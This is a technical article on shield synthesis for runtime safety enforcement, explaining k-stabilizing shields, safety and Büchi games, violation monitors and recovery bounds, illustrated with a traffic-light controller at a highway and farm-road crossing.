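# k-Stabilizing and Admissible Shields: Minimal Interference and Recovery in Runtime Safety Enforcement

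## What a shield is and what it promises

A shield is a small component that sits at the output of a larger system and replaces any output that would break a safety rule. An algorithm builds the shield from the rule alone. At each time step, the shield reads the system's input and output, and within that same step it emits either the original output or a safe substitute. The technique belongs to runtime enforcement, the part of computer science that deals with making a running system obey a rule when nobody has proved that it does. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware controllers, and later researchers applied them to drone missions and learning agents.

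Two older methods aim at the same certainty before the system runs. Model checking proves that a finished system obeys a rule, but it does not scale to large systems, and it needs the source code, which the buyer of a third-party chip component does not have. Reactive synthesis generates a correct system from its specification, but the specification must be complete, and writing one can be as hard as building the system by hand. A shield needs only the few rules that matter most. How hard it is to build depends on those rules and not on the system behind it, so a certifier could examine only the shield, or the algorithm that produced it, instead of the whole system.

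A shield can override any output, so it can also disrupt good behaviour that nobody specified, such as smooth traffic flow at a crossing. Most research on shields therefore concerns how little they can interfere and how soon they can stop.

Runtime enforcement is older than shields, but earlier enforcers intervened in ways that do not suit a controller. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses a mechanism that runs an automaton for the policy alongside the program and terminates the program at the first step for which the automaton has no transition. In one example, it stops any program that tries to send a message after reading a file. Termination is acceptable for a program on a computer, but a traffic light that halts still shows drivers something. Schneider recognised a version of this problem in rules that limit how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. The mechanism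 cannot enforce such rules, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

Other enforcers insert actions or suppress the program's own. *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) studies enforcers that hold actions in a buffer until the execution turns out to be safe. All of these change the number of steps or their timing. A reactive system, which responds to its surroundings step after step without end, must produce exactly one output per step, before the next input is known. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this requirement as instantaneity, which requires the enforcer to release exactly as many events as it has received.

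### The design, the rule and the safety game

The literature calls the guarded system the design and models it as a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its current state and input. A design D consists of a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀, an input alphabet Σ_I, an output alphabet Σ_O, a function δ that maps a state and an input to the next state, and a function λ that maps the same pair to an output. Each input or output is a combination of on/off signals, so a design with three output signals has eight possible outputs.

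The standard example is a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. It has one input, p, which is 1 when an emergency vehicle approaches, and two outputs, h for the highway light and f for the farm road light, each red (r) or green (g). The output gr means green for the highway and red for the farm road. A real controller may also synchronise with neighbouring lights, read car sensors and pedestrian buttons, and adjust its timing to the weather, but none of these features affect how the shield is built.

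The shield S, like the design D, is a Mealy machine. At each step it reads the design's input and output, then emits an output from the design's output alphabet Σ_O. The notation D ∘ S stands for the two machines in series. The shield can change the design's outputs but not its inputs, which come from the environment.

A safety specification φ is a rule whose violation can be detected after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired by later good behaviour. It is represented by a safety automaton, a finite automaton with a set F of safe states. The automaton reads a trace, which is a sequence of input-output pairs, one pair at a time. The trace satisfies φ if the automaton never leaves F while reading it. In contrast, "the farm road must eventually get a green light" is a liveness property. No finite trace violates it, because the light may always turn green later, so a shield that deviates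 only when it must would never act.

Waiting until the automaton reaches an unsafe state would often be too late. The construction therefore treats the automaton as a safety game between the environment and the system to find the last moment at which a correction still helps. In each state, the environment picks an input, then the system picks an output, and the pair determines the next state. The system wins if the play visits only safe states forever. The winning region W is the set of states from which the system can guarantee a win whatever the environment does. A standard algorithm computes W by starting with all safe states and repeatedly removing every state in which, for some input, no output leads to a remaining state. It stops when there are no more states to remove. Its running time is linear in the number of states and edges of the game.

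A state can be safe and still lie outside W. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with an automaton that has three states, r₀, r₁ and an unsafe state rₓ, with a single input i and a single output o. In r₀, the automaton stays put if the output equals the input and moves to r₁ otherwise. r₁ is safe, but from there the input alone determines whether the next state is rₓ, and the shield cannot control the input. The winning region W therefore contains only r₀, and the shield must intervene when an output would move the automaton from r₀ to r₁.

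A trace is wrong if its play contains a state outside W. An output is wrong if it turns a correct trace into a wrong one. The system could still guarantee safety before that output, but afterward the environment can force a violation. If the initial state lies outside W, no system can guarantee the specification, so no shield for it exists.

A shield may not change inputs, whereas the enforcer of Pinisetty and colleagues can edit the program's inputs as well as its outputs, which is useful when a sensor is faulty or compromised. Its condition for enforceability is therefore weaker: every non-violating state needs at least one input-output pair that avoids violation, while the winning region requires a safe output for every input. Their enforcer could let the automaton enter r₁ and then replace the next input with a harmless one. The program would receive the harmless value and the edited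 trace would satisfy the property, but the signal in the outside world would be unchanged.

### Two promises

The first promise is correctness, which means that the combination D ∘ S satisfies φ for every design D, even one that emits random outputs. An engineer can therefore replace the design without rebuilding the shield.

A correct shield can still be useless, however. A shield that outputs rr at every step, regardless of its input, is correct for every controller, because the two roads never have green together and emergency vehicles always get red on both lights. But it never lets a car cross. Bloem and colleagues warn against exactly this shield.

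A shield therefore also promises no unnecessary deviation. If a design D responds to inputs σ_I with outputs σ_O and the trace is not wrong, then S(σ_I, σ_O) = σ_O, meaning that the shield leaves the outputs unchanged. The all-red shield breaks this promise the first time it turns a harmless green light red. A plain wire that passes every output through would keep this promise but break the first, so a shield has to satisfy both. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) includes both in its definition of a shield.

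The 2015 definition of a shield required only correctness and treated interference separately, by comparing two distances. The first measures how far the shield's outputs deviate from the design's, and it grows with every step at which they differ. The second measures how badly the design violated the specification, and it is zero if there was no violation. In an optimal shield, the first distance never exceeds the second. An optimal shield therefore leaves the outputs of a correct design unchanged, and Bloem and colleagues show that it cannot deviate before a violation has become unavoidable. They leave the definitions of the distances open, so the comparison alone does not determine how much deviation one error may justify.

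A shield can easily keep both promises when the rules have no memory. For example, suppose the crossing has two rules: the output gg is never allowed, and the output must be rr when p = 1. Whether an output is acceptable depends only on the current step, so the entire shield fits in a truth table. In the table below, 0 means red, 1 means green, and h′ and f′ are the lights the shield sets.

| p | h | f | h′ | f′ | Effect |
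|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | passes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | passes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | passes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | corrected: both roads had green |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | passes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | corrected: emergency vehicle |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | corrected: emergency vehicle |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | corrected: emergency vehicle |

The shield leaves four rows of the table unchanged and corrects the other four. Three of the corrected rows involve an emergency vehicle, and there the shield must output rr. In the fourth, the table uses gr, but rg or rr would also keep both promises, because a step where the outputs differ counts as one deviation however many lamps differ. Two formulas express the table: h′ = ¬p ∧ h, and f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f. The shield keeps a green for the highway unless an emergency vehicle is coming, and keeps a green for the farm road unless an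 emergency vehicle is coming or the controller also gave the highway a green. Bloem and colleagues' tool produced a shield for these two rules with three logic gates and no memory elements.

### What a correction leaves unsettled

With these two rules, an error has no effect on later steps. The automaton has a single safe state and every correction leads back to it, so the next output is checked without regard to earlier ones. Most rules worth enforcing do depend on earlier outputs. For example, if we add the rule that green may not move from one road to the other without an intervening rr, the lights the controller may show now depend on the ones it showed just before.

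A correction changes the lights but not the controller's internal state. Suppose both lights are red and the controller outputs gg. The shield must replace this with rg, gr or rr, which are all safe. Afterwards, the controller may continue as if it had output any one of the three, and the shield cannot determine which because it observes only inputs and outputs. The controller may therefore be acting from a different state of the specification than the one the lights are in. Until the two states agree again, outputs that are reasonable from the controller's state can violate the specification.

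Könighofer and colleagues compare two shields on this error, with a controller that outputs gr next. The first shield replaces gg with rg. Passing the next gr through would then switch green directly from one light to the other, so the shield has to deviate a second time and show rr. The second shield replaces gg with rr, from which gr is legal, and hands back control after one step. Both shields are correct, and neither changes an output before the error. The next output could not be predicted from the trace at the moment of the error, but rr was the better choice because every legal output can follow it.

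The formal guarantees do not distinguish between the two, and they are weaker than they look. Once a trace leaves the winning region, it stays wrong however it continues, so the guarantee of no unnecessary deviation does not constrain the shield after the first wrong output. A shield that copies the controller until the controller's first mistake and then outputs rr forever therefore satisfies the 2017 definition.

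Pinisetty and colleagues close part of this gap with a stricter condition, which they call transparency. Their enforcer must pass every event that is acceptable after what the enforcer itself has released, including events that come after an error. It still does not look ahead. When it has to edit an output, it can substitute any safe one, and they suggest making it deterministic by storing one substitute for each situation in a table in advance. At the crossing, the stored substitute could be rg both when the lights show rr and when they show rg. If the controller then output gg once, followed by a long highway phase of gr, the enforcer would keep the farm road green for the whole phase. Each of those edits is necessary given the one before it, but no others would have been needed if the first had been rr.

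The definition therefore lacks a measure of how much deviation a single error may cause, and the idea for one came from robust synthesis. That field starts from specifications that guarantee good behaviour only while the environment meets certain assumptions, and that allow the system to do anything once the environment violates them. *Synthesizing robust systems* (Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, 2009) aims for systems in which a small number of environment failures causes only a small number of system failures. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) presents a tool extension that guarantees a version of this, in which finitely many violations of the safety assumptions lead to only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees.

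The 2015 shield algorithm builds directly on this work, in particular on *Synthesizing robust systems* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014). Robust synthesis produces a whole system, however, while a shield has to fit any design. For a shield, the design is therefore part of the environment, and the design's wrong outputs are the failures. Safety violations are no longer allowed, and the goal is to keep the number of deviations per failure small. Bloem and colleagues turned this goal into a time limit, under which the shield may deviate for at most k consecutive steps after a wrong output.

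## 2015: the k-stabilizing shield and how it is synthesized

Bloem and colleagues obtain the limit of k steps by specifying the two distances that their general framework leaves open. In this framework, the rules of the specification φ that the design has been proven to satisfy form the valid subset φᵛ, and the shield has to correct only possible violations of the other rules. A generic shield makes D ∘ S satisfy all of φ for every design D that satisfies φᵛ. If φᵛ is empty, the shield guarantees correctness for any design.

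### Deviation in proportion to severity

The distance d^σ between the design's output trace and the shield's is zero when the two traces are equal. It stays the same at each step where they agree and strictly increases at each step where they differ, so the simplest choice is to count the differing steps.

The severity of a violation, written d^L, need only be zero for every trace that satisfies the specification. One way to obtain it from d^σ is to count the steps at which the design's output trace differs from the nearest output trace that would have satisfied the specification under the same inputs. If a traffic controller gives both roads green once and makes no other mistake, changing that step repairs the trace, so the distance is 1. If no output trace could have satisfied the specification under the given inputs, the distance is 0 because the design is not at fault.

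Let L(φ) be the set of traces that satisfy φ. A shield S is an optimal generic shield if two conditions hold for all input traces σ_I and output traces σ_O that together satisfy φᵛ:

1. d^L(L(φ), (σ_I, S(σ_I, σ_O))) = 0
2. d^σ(σ_O, S(σ_I, σ_O)) ≤ d^L(L(φ), (σ_I, σ_O))

The first condition is correctness. The second is minimum interference, since it lets the shield deviate only as far as the violation was severe.

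The second condition prevents an optimal shield from deviating before a violation is unavoidable. Suppose the shield has already deviated, although the trace so far still has a continuation that satisfies φ. Along that continuation, d^L is 0, but d^σ is already positive and never decreases. The deviation therefore exceeds the severity, which contradicts the second condition.

In this proof, a violation counts as avoidable if any continuation satisfies φ, even one that depends on convenient inputs from the environment. A shield sometimes has to act before those inputs arrive. In the earlier example with the states r₀, r₁ and rₓ, it must correct any output that would move the automaton to r₁, because an input of 1 at the next step would then lead to rₓ. But the next input may be 0, and the design's own trace may then satisfy the rule. In that case d^L is 0 and the shield has deviated unnecessarily.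 No shield can be optimal for this rule if the distances meet their definitions and d^L is positive for every violation.

The k-stabilizing shield resolves the conflict in favour of safety. It treats a violation as unavoidable once future inputs could force it, which happens when the automaton would leave the winning region. It therefore sometimes corrects an output that would have done no harm. Later work kept this criterion. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes classical shields as disabling exactly those actions that can force the system into an unsafe state in the future. The paper also reduces its own problem, which adds limits on quantities such as a vehicle's speed and acceleration, to a safety game.

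### A recovery phase of k steps

After an error, a k-stabilizing shield may deviate for at most k steps, counting the step of the error. These steps form its recovery phase. Bloem and colleagues assume that errors are rare. If a second error occurs during the recovery phase, the shield enters fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the specification but no longer limits its deviations.

To fit this into the framework, they let both distances take only the values 0 and ∞. The severity d^L starts at 0 and becomes ∞ when the shield enters fail-safe mode. The deviation d^σ starts at 0 and becomes ∞ if the outputs differ at a step outside a recovery phase. Outside fail-safe mode, the condition d^σ ≤ d^L forces d^σ to be 0, so every deviation must fall inside a recovery phase. In fail-safe mode, the condition is d^σ ≤ ∞, which always holds.

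These two functions do not quite match the framework, because the general definition requires d^σ to grow at every step where the outputs differ, whereas here it stays at 0 throughout a recovery phase. The proof about optimal shields relies on that growth, so it does not apply here. The k-stabilizing shield does not deviate too early because the algorithm builds it from a game that prevents this.

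In the 2017 journal version, Könighofer and colleagues dropped the distances and defined the time limit directly. They start from a correct output trace and suppose that transmission errors corrupt its outputs at a set of steps E. The shield receives only the corrupted trace. It must produce a trace that satisfies φ, and each step j at which it deviates must fall within k steps of an error i in E. They write this as j − i ≤ k, which allows one step too many, because their text counts the step of the error among the k. The bound that matches the text is 0 ≤ j − i < k, and it must hold whatever the correct trace was. This definition covers any number of errors, however close together, while the 2015 shield no longer guarantees its time limit after two errors in quick succession.

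The 2015 construction enforces the limit with a counter c that starts at 0. An error sets c to k, and each later step without an error lowers it by one until it reaches 0. The shield may deviate at a step if c is above 0 after that step. If a second error occurs while c is above 1, the shield enters fail-safe mode. For k = 3 and an error at step t, the counter changes as follows.

| Step | Counter before | Counter after | May the shield deviate? | Effect of another error at this step |
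|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 3 | yes | (first error) |
| t + 1 | 3 | 2 | yes | fail-safe mode |
| t + 2 | 2 | 1 | yes | fail-safe mode |
| t + 3 | 1 | 0 | no | new recovery phase |

The threshold is 1 rather than 0 because the counter is still 1 when the recovery phase has just ended. An error at step t + 3 comes after three full steps of recovery, so it starts a new phase like any other error.

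A larger k therefore has two drawbacks. Recovery may take longer, and a second error within the k − 1 steps after an error permanently removes the time limit on recovery. The shield then stays in fail-safe mode however well the design behaves afterwards, and it could show red to both roads forever without breaking any of its guarantees. A 1-stabilizing shield can never enter fail-safe mode, because its counter never rises above 1, and it deviates only at the steps where errors occur.

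### Tracking where the design may be

The five-step synthesis algorithm builds three monitors, combines them with the specification into a safety game, and computes a winning strategy for that game. Most of the difficulty is in the first monitor, the violation monitor, which must detect errors in the design's output even after earlier errors have left the design's position in the specification uncertain.

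The crossing of the highway and the farm road shows the difficulty once all three of its rules apply: never gg, only rr when p = 1, and no switch of green between the roads without an rr in between. The safety automaton for these rules has three safe states, named after the lights last shown: H when the highway has green, F when the farm road has green, and B when both lights are red. When p = 0, the controller may output gr or rr from H, rg or rr from F, and gr, rg or rr from B. When p = 1, it may output only rr. Any other output leads to an unsafe state. The system can always continue with rr, so all three safe states belong to the winning region.

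Suppose the automaton is in F and the controller outputs gg. The legal outputs were rg, which leads to F, and rr, which leads to B. The controller may continue from either state, so a monitor that picked one could judge the next outputs wrongly. Bloem and colleagues therefore have the monitor track both at once.

The technique is a subset construction, a standard method in automata theory in which each state of a new machine is a set of states of the old one. After an error, the monitor collects every state in the winning region W that the automaton could have reached under the current input. It then narrows the set as further outputs arrive. An output counts as a new error only if it is wrong from every state in the set. Bloem and colleagues call this an "innocent until proved guilty" philosophy.

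For example, gg in F results in the set {F, B}. If the next output is gr with p = 0, it is wrong from F but legal from B, so the monitor drops F, records no error and moves to H. If the next output is instead rg with p = 1, it is wrong from both states, so the monitor records a second error. The tracked set then becomes {B}, which removes the uncertainty, because rr was the only legal output with an emergency vehicle approaching.

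A state of the full violation monitor consists of a set u of tracked states together with the counter c. There is also one special state u_E for fail-safe mode. The monitor starts with the initial state of the automaton as its only tracked state and with c = 0. Four rules govern each step:

1. From u_E, the monitor always stays in u_E.
2. If c > 1 and the output is wrong from every state in u, the monitor moves to u_E.
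3. If c ≤ 1 and the output is wrong from every state in u, the new set contains every state of W that some output could have reached from u under the current input. The counter becomes k.
4. If the output is acceptable from at least one state in u, the new set contains the successors of those states only. The counter falls by one, unless it is already 0.

For the crossing, the monitor can reach six sets: {H}, {B}, {F}, {H, B}, {F, B} and {H, F, B}. The table below gives the next set for each kind of output and marks the errors. The four sets that contain B have identical rows in Bloem and colleagues' transition table, so they share one row here.

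| Tracked states | rr | p = 0, gr | p = 0, rg | p = 0, gg | p = 1, not rr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | B | H | H, B (error) | H, B (error) | B (error) |
| F | B | F, B (error) | F | F, B (error) | B (error) |
| B, alone or with others | B | H | F | H, F, B (error) | B (error) |

The rows coincide because every output that is legal from H or F is also legal from B and leads to the same state, so tracking H or F alongside B makes no difference. If a specification has no such neutral state, the monitor may have to distinguish between several possibilities for longer.

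The monitor can miss a real error. In the example with gg in F, the controller may have continued from F and then switched straight to gr, which would be a second error. The monitor doesn't record it, because the outputs are also consistent with the controller making no second error. This does not endanger safety, because the monitor only determines when the shield may deviate. A separate copy of the specification tracks the lights the shield actually shows, and the shield must keep that copy safe regardless of what the monitor records.

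A stricter monitor could count one mistake as two. Suppose k = 2 and the monitor tracked only F after the gg. A controller that continued with gr, as if it had shown rr, would then appear to commit a second error one step after the first. The shield would enter fail-safe mode and permanently lose its time limit because of a single mistake. The earlier work on robust synthesis relied on heuristics and user input to choose the state from which to continue monitoring. Bloem and colleagues replaced these with the subset construction to avoid such double counting.

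The construction still assumes that the design continues as if it had produced some legal output. A faulty design may land in a state that no legal output would have reached, and its next outputs may then count as new errors even though they follow from the first one. Bloem and colleagues mention a variation in which the monitor continues from the set of all states after an error. Fewer outputs then count as new errors, but the shield is harder to build because it has to handle more possible continuations.

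The violation monitor has been the most durable part of the 2015 method. The 2023 textbook *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* presents the same sequence, a winning region followed by a subset construction, and uses it for admissible shields.

### From three monitors to a game

The second component, the validity monitor, applies only if the valid subset φᵛ contains rules. It treats the automaton for φᵛ as a safety game, computes the winning region, and uses one bit to record whether the design has ever left that region. If the design has left it, the assumption about the design was false, and the shield may behave arbitrarily from then on. The algorithm can use this freedom to find a smaller shield.

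This freedom weakens the safety guarantee. Suppose an engineer wrongly believes that the traffic controller never outputs gg and puts that rule into φᵛ. After the first gg, the shield may show green to both roads. Bloem and colleagues left φᵛ empty in all their experiments and note that omitting the validity monitor simplifies the construction. The 2017 version omits the monitor.

The third component, the deviation monitor, is in state t₁ if the shield's output differed from the design's in the last step, and in state t₀ otherwise.

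In the fourth step, the algorithm runs the three monitors in parallel with an automaton for the full specification φ. This produces a safety game with states (u, t, v′, q), where u is the state of the violation monitor, now including its counter, t that of the deviation monitor, v′ that of the validity monitor, and q that of the specification automaton. At each step, the environment chooses both the input σ_I and the design's output σ_O, because the shield must work with any design. The shield then chooses its own output σ_O′. The violation and validity monitors read σ_O, the specification automaton reads σ_O′, and the deviation monitor compares the two.

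The specification automaton covers all of φ, including rules the design already satisfies. Otherwise, a correction for one rule could break another that the design satisfies on its own.

A state of this game is safe if the design has broken the assumption φᵛ. In all other cases, it is safe if it meets both of these conditions:

- The specification state q is safe, so the lights that the shield shows break no rule.
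- If the counter is 0, the deviation monitor is in t₀, so the shield has not deviated outside a recovery phase.

The algorithm checks these conditions on the state after each step. An error sets the counter to k within the same step, so the shield may correct the wrong output immediately. In fail-safe mode there is no counter, and the second condition no longer restricts the shield, but the first still applies.

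Finally, the algorithm solves the game. A winning strategy assigns an output to each combination of game state, input and design output so that the play never reaches an unsafe state. The shield is this strategy implemented as a Mealy machine. The algorithm starts with k = 1. If the game has no winning strategy, it raises k by one and builds a new game.

The running time depends on the number of states in the specification and on k. Let |R| be the number of states of the automaton for the rules to enforce, and |V| the number for the valid subset. The tracked sets are subsets of R, so there are at most 2^|R| of them. With the counter, the fail-safe state and the other components, the game has at most

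((k + 1) · 2^|R| + 1) · 2|V| · 2 · |R| · |V|

states. The number of edges is at most the square of this. Since the solving time is linear in states and edges, the total is O(k² · 2^(2|R|) · |V|⁴ · |R|²). The exponential term comes entirely from the subset construction. For the crossing, with three safe states, one unsafe state, no valid subset and k = 1, the formula allows 528 game states. That figure is far above what the game needs, since the violation monitor can reach only six of the sixteen possible subsets.

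### The shield at the crossing

For the three traffic rules, the algorithm succeeds on its first attempt, with k = 1. The shield leaves every legal output unchanged and replaces every wrong one with rr.

The monitor's table shows why this is enough. Every entry marked as an error leads to a set that contains B, and the lights are in B after the shield shows rr. From such a set, an output counts as correct exactly when it is legal from B. The shield can therefore forward the next correct output without breaking a rule. If the next output is another error, the shield starts a new one-step recovery phase and shows rr again.

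Bloem and colleagues tested the shield on a textbook traffic-light controller with a timer and a sensor for cars on the farm road, after adding two bugs to it. The first bug makes the controller switch from rg to gr without passing through rr if the last car leaves the farm road at one particular moment at the end of its green phase. The second occurs when the controller responds to an emergency vehicle, because it turns the highway light red but not the farm road light. Both bugs could easily go unnoticed, because the first needs unusual timing and the second has no effect when the farm road light is already red, as it is most of the time.

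The table gives the fifteen steps recorded in the published trace, whose sixteenth and last column only marks that the run continues. The table's second column lists the specification states that the monitor tracks before each step.

| Step | Tracked states | p | Controller | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H | 0 | gr | gr |
| 1 | H | 1 | rr | rr |
| 2 | B | 0 | gr | gr |
| 3 | H | 0 | rr | rr |
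| 4 | B | 0 | rr | rr |
| 5 | B | 0 | rg | rg |
| 6 | F | 0 | rg | rg |
| 7 | F | 0 | gr (error) | rr |
| 8 | F, B | 0 | gr | gr |
| 9 | H | 0 | gr | gr |
| 10 | H | 0 | rr | rr |
| 11 | B | 0 | rr | rr |
| 12 | B | 1 | rg (error) | rr |
| 13 | B | 0 | rr | rr |
| 14 | B | 0 | rr | rr |

An emergency vehicle approaches at step 1, but the second bug has no visible effect because the farm road already has red. The first bug appears at step 7, when the controller gives green to the highway although the farm road had green at step 6. The shield outputs rr instead. The legal outputs were rg and rr, so the monitor tracks both F and B. At step 8 the controller outputs gr again, which is legal only from B, so the monitor discards F and the shield passes the output on. The shield has deviated once, delaying the highway's green by one step.

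The controller never showed rr at step 7 and was never in a state that corresponds to B, because the bug made it skip that phase. The monitor's explanation of the past is therefore wrong, but it still correctly predicts the controller's next outputs, which is all the shield needs to hand back control.

The shield could also have shown rg at step 7, but it would then have had to deviate a second time at step 8, showing rr when the controller output gr, as in the earlier comparison of two shields.

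In the game for k = 1, the shield loses if it outputs rg at step 7, because the environment can then choose gr at step 8. After step 7, the counter is at 1 and the tracked set is {F, B}. Since gr is legal from B, the monitor records no new error and the counter falls to 0. The shield can then no longer deviate, so it must output gr. But the specification automaton, which follows the lights actually shown, is in F, and gr leads from F to an unsafe state. If the shield outputs rr at step 7 instead, the automaton is in B, and gr leads safely to H.

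At step 12, an emergency vehicle approaches while the controller gives green to the farm road. The only legal correction for this error is rr. The monitor then tracks B alone, and the shield passes the controller's next output, rr, unchanged.

With k = 2, the option rg would also win, because the counter would still permit a deviation at step 8. The game's safe states allow unnecessary deviations within a recovery phase, so a 2-stabilizing shield could even show rr at step 7 and then block a legal gr at step 8. It would also be more fragile at this crossing, because it would enter fail-safe mode if the controller output gg at step 8, whereas the 1-stabilizing shield would correct the output and continue. The quality of the result therefore depends on finding the smallest k that works, and for some specifications no finite k works.

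## 2015: when a bound on recovery exists, and the first experiments

The search for k starts at 1 and works upwards, so it finds the smallest k for which the shield wins the safety game, if one exists. If none exists, the search would never end, because losing the game for k = 20 does not show whether the shield would win for k = 21. The tool that Bloem and colleagues wrote therefore stops at a user-set limit. An engineer whose search reaches that limit does not know whether to raise it or rewrite the rules.

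### A rule for which no k works

An example in the appendix to the 2015 paper shows how this can happen. A design has two outputs, o₁ and o₂, written as two digits, so 10 means that o₁ is true and o₂ is false. The output must either be 10 at every step or begin with 0 at every step. The automaton starts in r₀. The output 10 leads to r₁, where only 10 is legal. The outputs 00 and 01 lead to r₂, where only those two are legal. Any other output from any of these states leads to the unsafe state.

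A controller can satisfy the rule by always outputting 10. If the first output is instead 11, the only wrong output in r₀, the shield must replace it immediately. Replacing it with 10 commits the shield to r₁, and replacing it with 00 or 01 commits it to r₂. The design can then continue on the branch the shield did not choose. The table shows both cases.

| Step | Design | Shield that chose 10 | Design | Shield that chose 00 |
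|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 (error) | 10 | 11 (error) | 00 |
| 1 | 00 | 10 | 10 | 00 |
| 2 | 00 | 10 | 10 | 00 |
| 3 and later | 00 | 10 | 10 | 00 |

The design makes only one error in each run. After step 0, the violation monitor tracks both r₁ and r₂, and every later output is legal from one of them, so the monitor records no further violations. The shield still cannot copy the design, because switching branches would break the rule. For any k, the counter in the game reaches 0 at step k, and the shield loses because it must then either break the rule or deviate when it is no longer allowed to.

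At the traffic crossing, the shield avoided this by showing rr, because every legal output can follow rr. The rule with two branches has no such neutral state. A rule that lets a device choose one of two communication protocols at start-up but forbids switching later would have the same problem. The problem can also arise without a permanent choice. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes a drone mission in which one violation can cause endless deviation.

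Even when no k exists, the outputs agree again after one step if the design continues on the branch that the shield chose. The shield cannot force the design to do this.

### A game that settles whether k exists

To find out whether any finite k works, Bloem and colleagues replace the counter c, which grows with k, by a counter d with only three values. The value 2 means that recovery is still under way, however long it takes. The shield also gets an additional output r, invisible to the outside world, with which it declares recovery over. The counter follows these rules:

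- It starts at 0. An error sets it to 2, or triggers fail-safe mode if it was already 2.
- If d is 2 and the shield sets r, the counter drops to 1.
- If d is 1 and no error occurs, the counter drops to 0. The appendix prints 1 here, but this must be a misprint, because d could then never return to 0.

As before, the shield may deviate only if the counter is above 0 after the step. With these rules alone, it could deviate forever by never setting r. The construction prevents this with a Büchi game, in which the shield wins only if the play visits accepting states infinitely often. A state is accepting only if d is at most 1, so the shield must eventually end each recovery phase.

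A Büchi condition depends only on what happens infinitely often. The shield could therefore show green to both roads once and still win, as long as it recovered infinitely often afterwards. To rule this out, the game includes two bits of memory. One records whether the shield's outputs have ever broken the specification, and the other records whether the shield has ever deviated with d at 0. Once either bit is set, no later state is accepting.

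The appendix does not say how to treat fail-safe mode, which has no counter value. This mode has to count as accepting, because otherwise a design could defeat every shield by making two errors in a row. Könighofer and colleagues state this in 2017. They also simplify the construction by solving a safety game first and then playing the Büchi game with only the safe moves, so the two bits are no longer needed.

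For the rule with two branches, the shield loses the Büchi game. After the error, it can either leave d at 2 forever, which violates the Büchi condition, or declare recovery over and then deviate illegally. A solver can establish in a finite computation that no k exists, which the upward search could not do. The same game later became the basis for shields that recover with the design's cooperation.

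### Why winning this game gives a bound

The Büchi condition requires recovery phases to end infinitely often, which is weaker than requiring each to end within k steps. Bloem and colleagues point out that the first phase could take 2 steps, the second 4, the third 8, and so on. Every phase ends, so the shield wins the game, but no single k bounds the lengths of all the phases.

A shield that behaved like this would have to count its recovery phases, and no finite memory can hold a count that grows without bound. A shield never needs such a count, because whenever the system can win a Büchi game, it can also win with a memoryless strategy, which chooses the output using only the current game state and the environment's latest move.

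Suppose that a shield with such a strategy has a recovery phase longer than the number of states in the game. Some state must then occur twice during the phase. The environment can keep repeating the moves it made between the two occurrences, and the shield will respond as it did the first time, so the phase would never end and the strategy would not be winning. Therefore no recovery phase is longer than the number of states, and the shield is k-stabilizing for some finite k.

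This argument also means that the upward search can in principle stop once k reaches the number of game states, since no shield needs a larger k. That number is too large to be a useful limit in practice. For a specification with 12 states, even the simpler game that Könighofer and colleagues use can have almost 200,000 states.

The argument depends on the game being finite. In a game with infinitely many states, a play can pass through new states during ever longer waits between visits to accepting states, so even a memoryless strategy that wins the ordinary Büchi game may give no bound. *Infinite-state games with finitary conditions* (2013) studies such games and distinguishes several stronger forms of the Büchi condition. The bounded form requires some limit on the waits, and the bounded uniform form fixes that limit N in advance. The search with the counter c solves a bounded uniform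 problem for one k at a time, whereas the appendix needs only the bounded form.

Solving the Büchi game also gives the value of k. The standard algorithm has two nested loops, called fixpoint computations because each runs until its result stops changing. The inner loop starts with the accepting states and repeatedly adds every state from which the shield can force the play into the current set in one step, whatever the environment does. From a state added in round i, the shield needs at most i steps to end recovery. The outer loop discards accepting states from which the shield cannot force another visit to an accepting state, then restarts the inner loop with the rest. When there are none left to discard, the number of rounds in the last run of the inner loop is k, the maximum length of a recovery phase.

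This k may not be the smallest possible, because the three-valued counter allows deviation for two steps after every error even if k = 1 would have been enough. Bloem and colleagues suggest measuring k with the Büchi game and then lowering it with the original counter until the shield can no longer win. Könighofer and colleagues made the Büchi game their standard method. They replace the three-valued counter with an on/off flag and prove that the resulting shield has the smallest possible k.

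### What the computation costs

The subset construction contributes a factor of 2^(2|R|) to the original method's time bound, where |R| is the number of states in the automaton for the rules to enforce. Each additional state multiplies the bound by at least four. Adding a rule increases the bound more than adding a state, because the algorithm combines the rules' automata into one whose number of states is the product of theirs.

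The Büchi game removes the factor k² from the bound but takes longer to solve. According to Könighofer and colleagues, solving a safety game with m states and n edges takes time proportional to m + n, and solving a Büchi game takes time proportional to m · n. Their theorem gives a total time of O(|Q|³ · 2^|Q|), where |Q| is the number of states in the specification. Multiplying the numbers in their proof gives |Q|³ · 2^(3|Q|), so the printed bound is too low.

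Neither bound predicts actual running times well. For one specification with 259 states, the factor 2^(2|R|) is 2^518, yet the 2015 tool took 33 seconds. Running time depends on how many sets of states the monitor can reach, which for many rules is a small fraction of the total.

### Two shields at work

Bloem and colleagues tested their tool on a computer with a laptop processor and 8 GB of memory. The tool outputs the shield in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and can verify it with a model checker.

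For the traffic crossing with all three rules, it produced a 1-stabilizing shield in a fraction of a second. After optimization, the circuit had 5 latches, which store one bit each, and 41 logic gates. It was still larger than necessary, because the shield needs only three states, which would fit in two latches. Most of the circuit's states were unreachable or equivalent to others.

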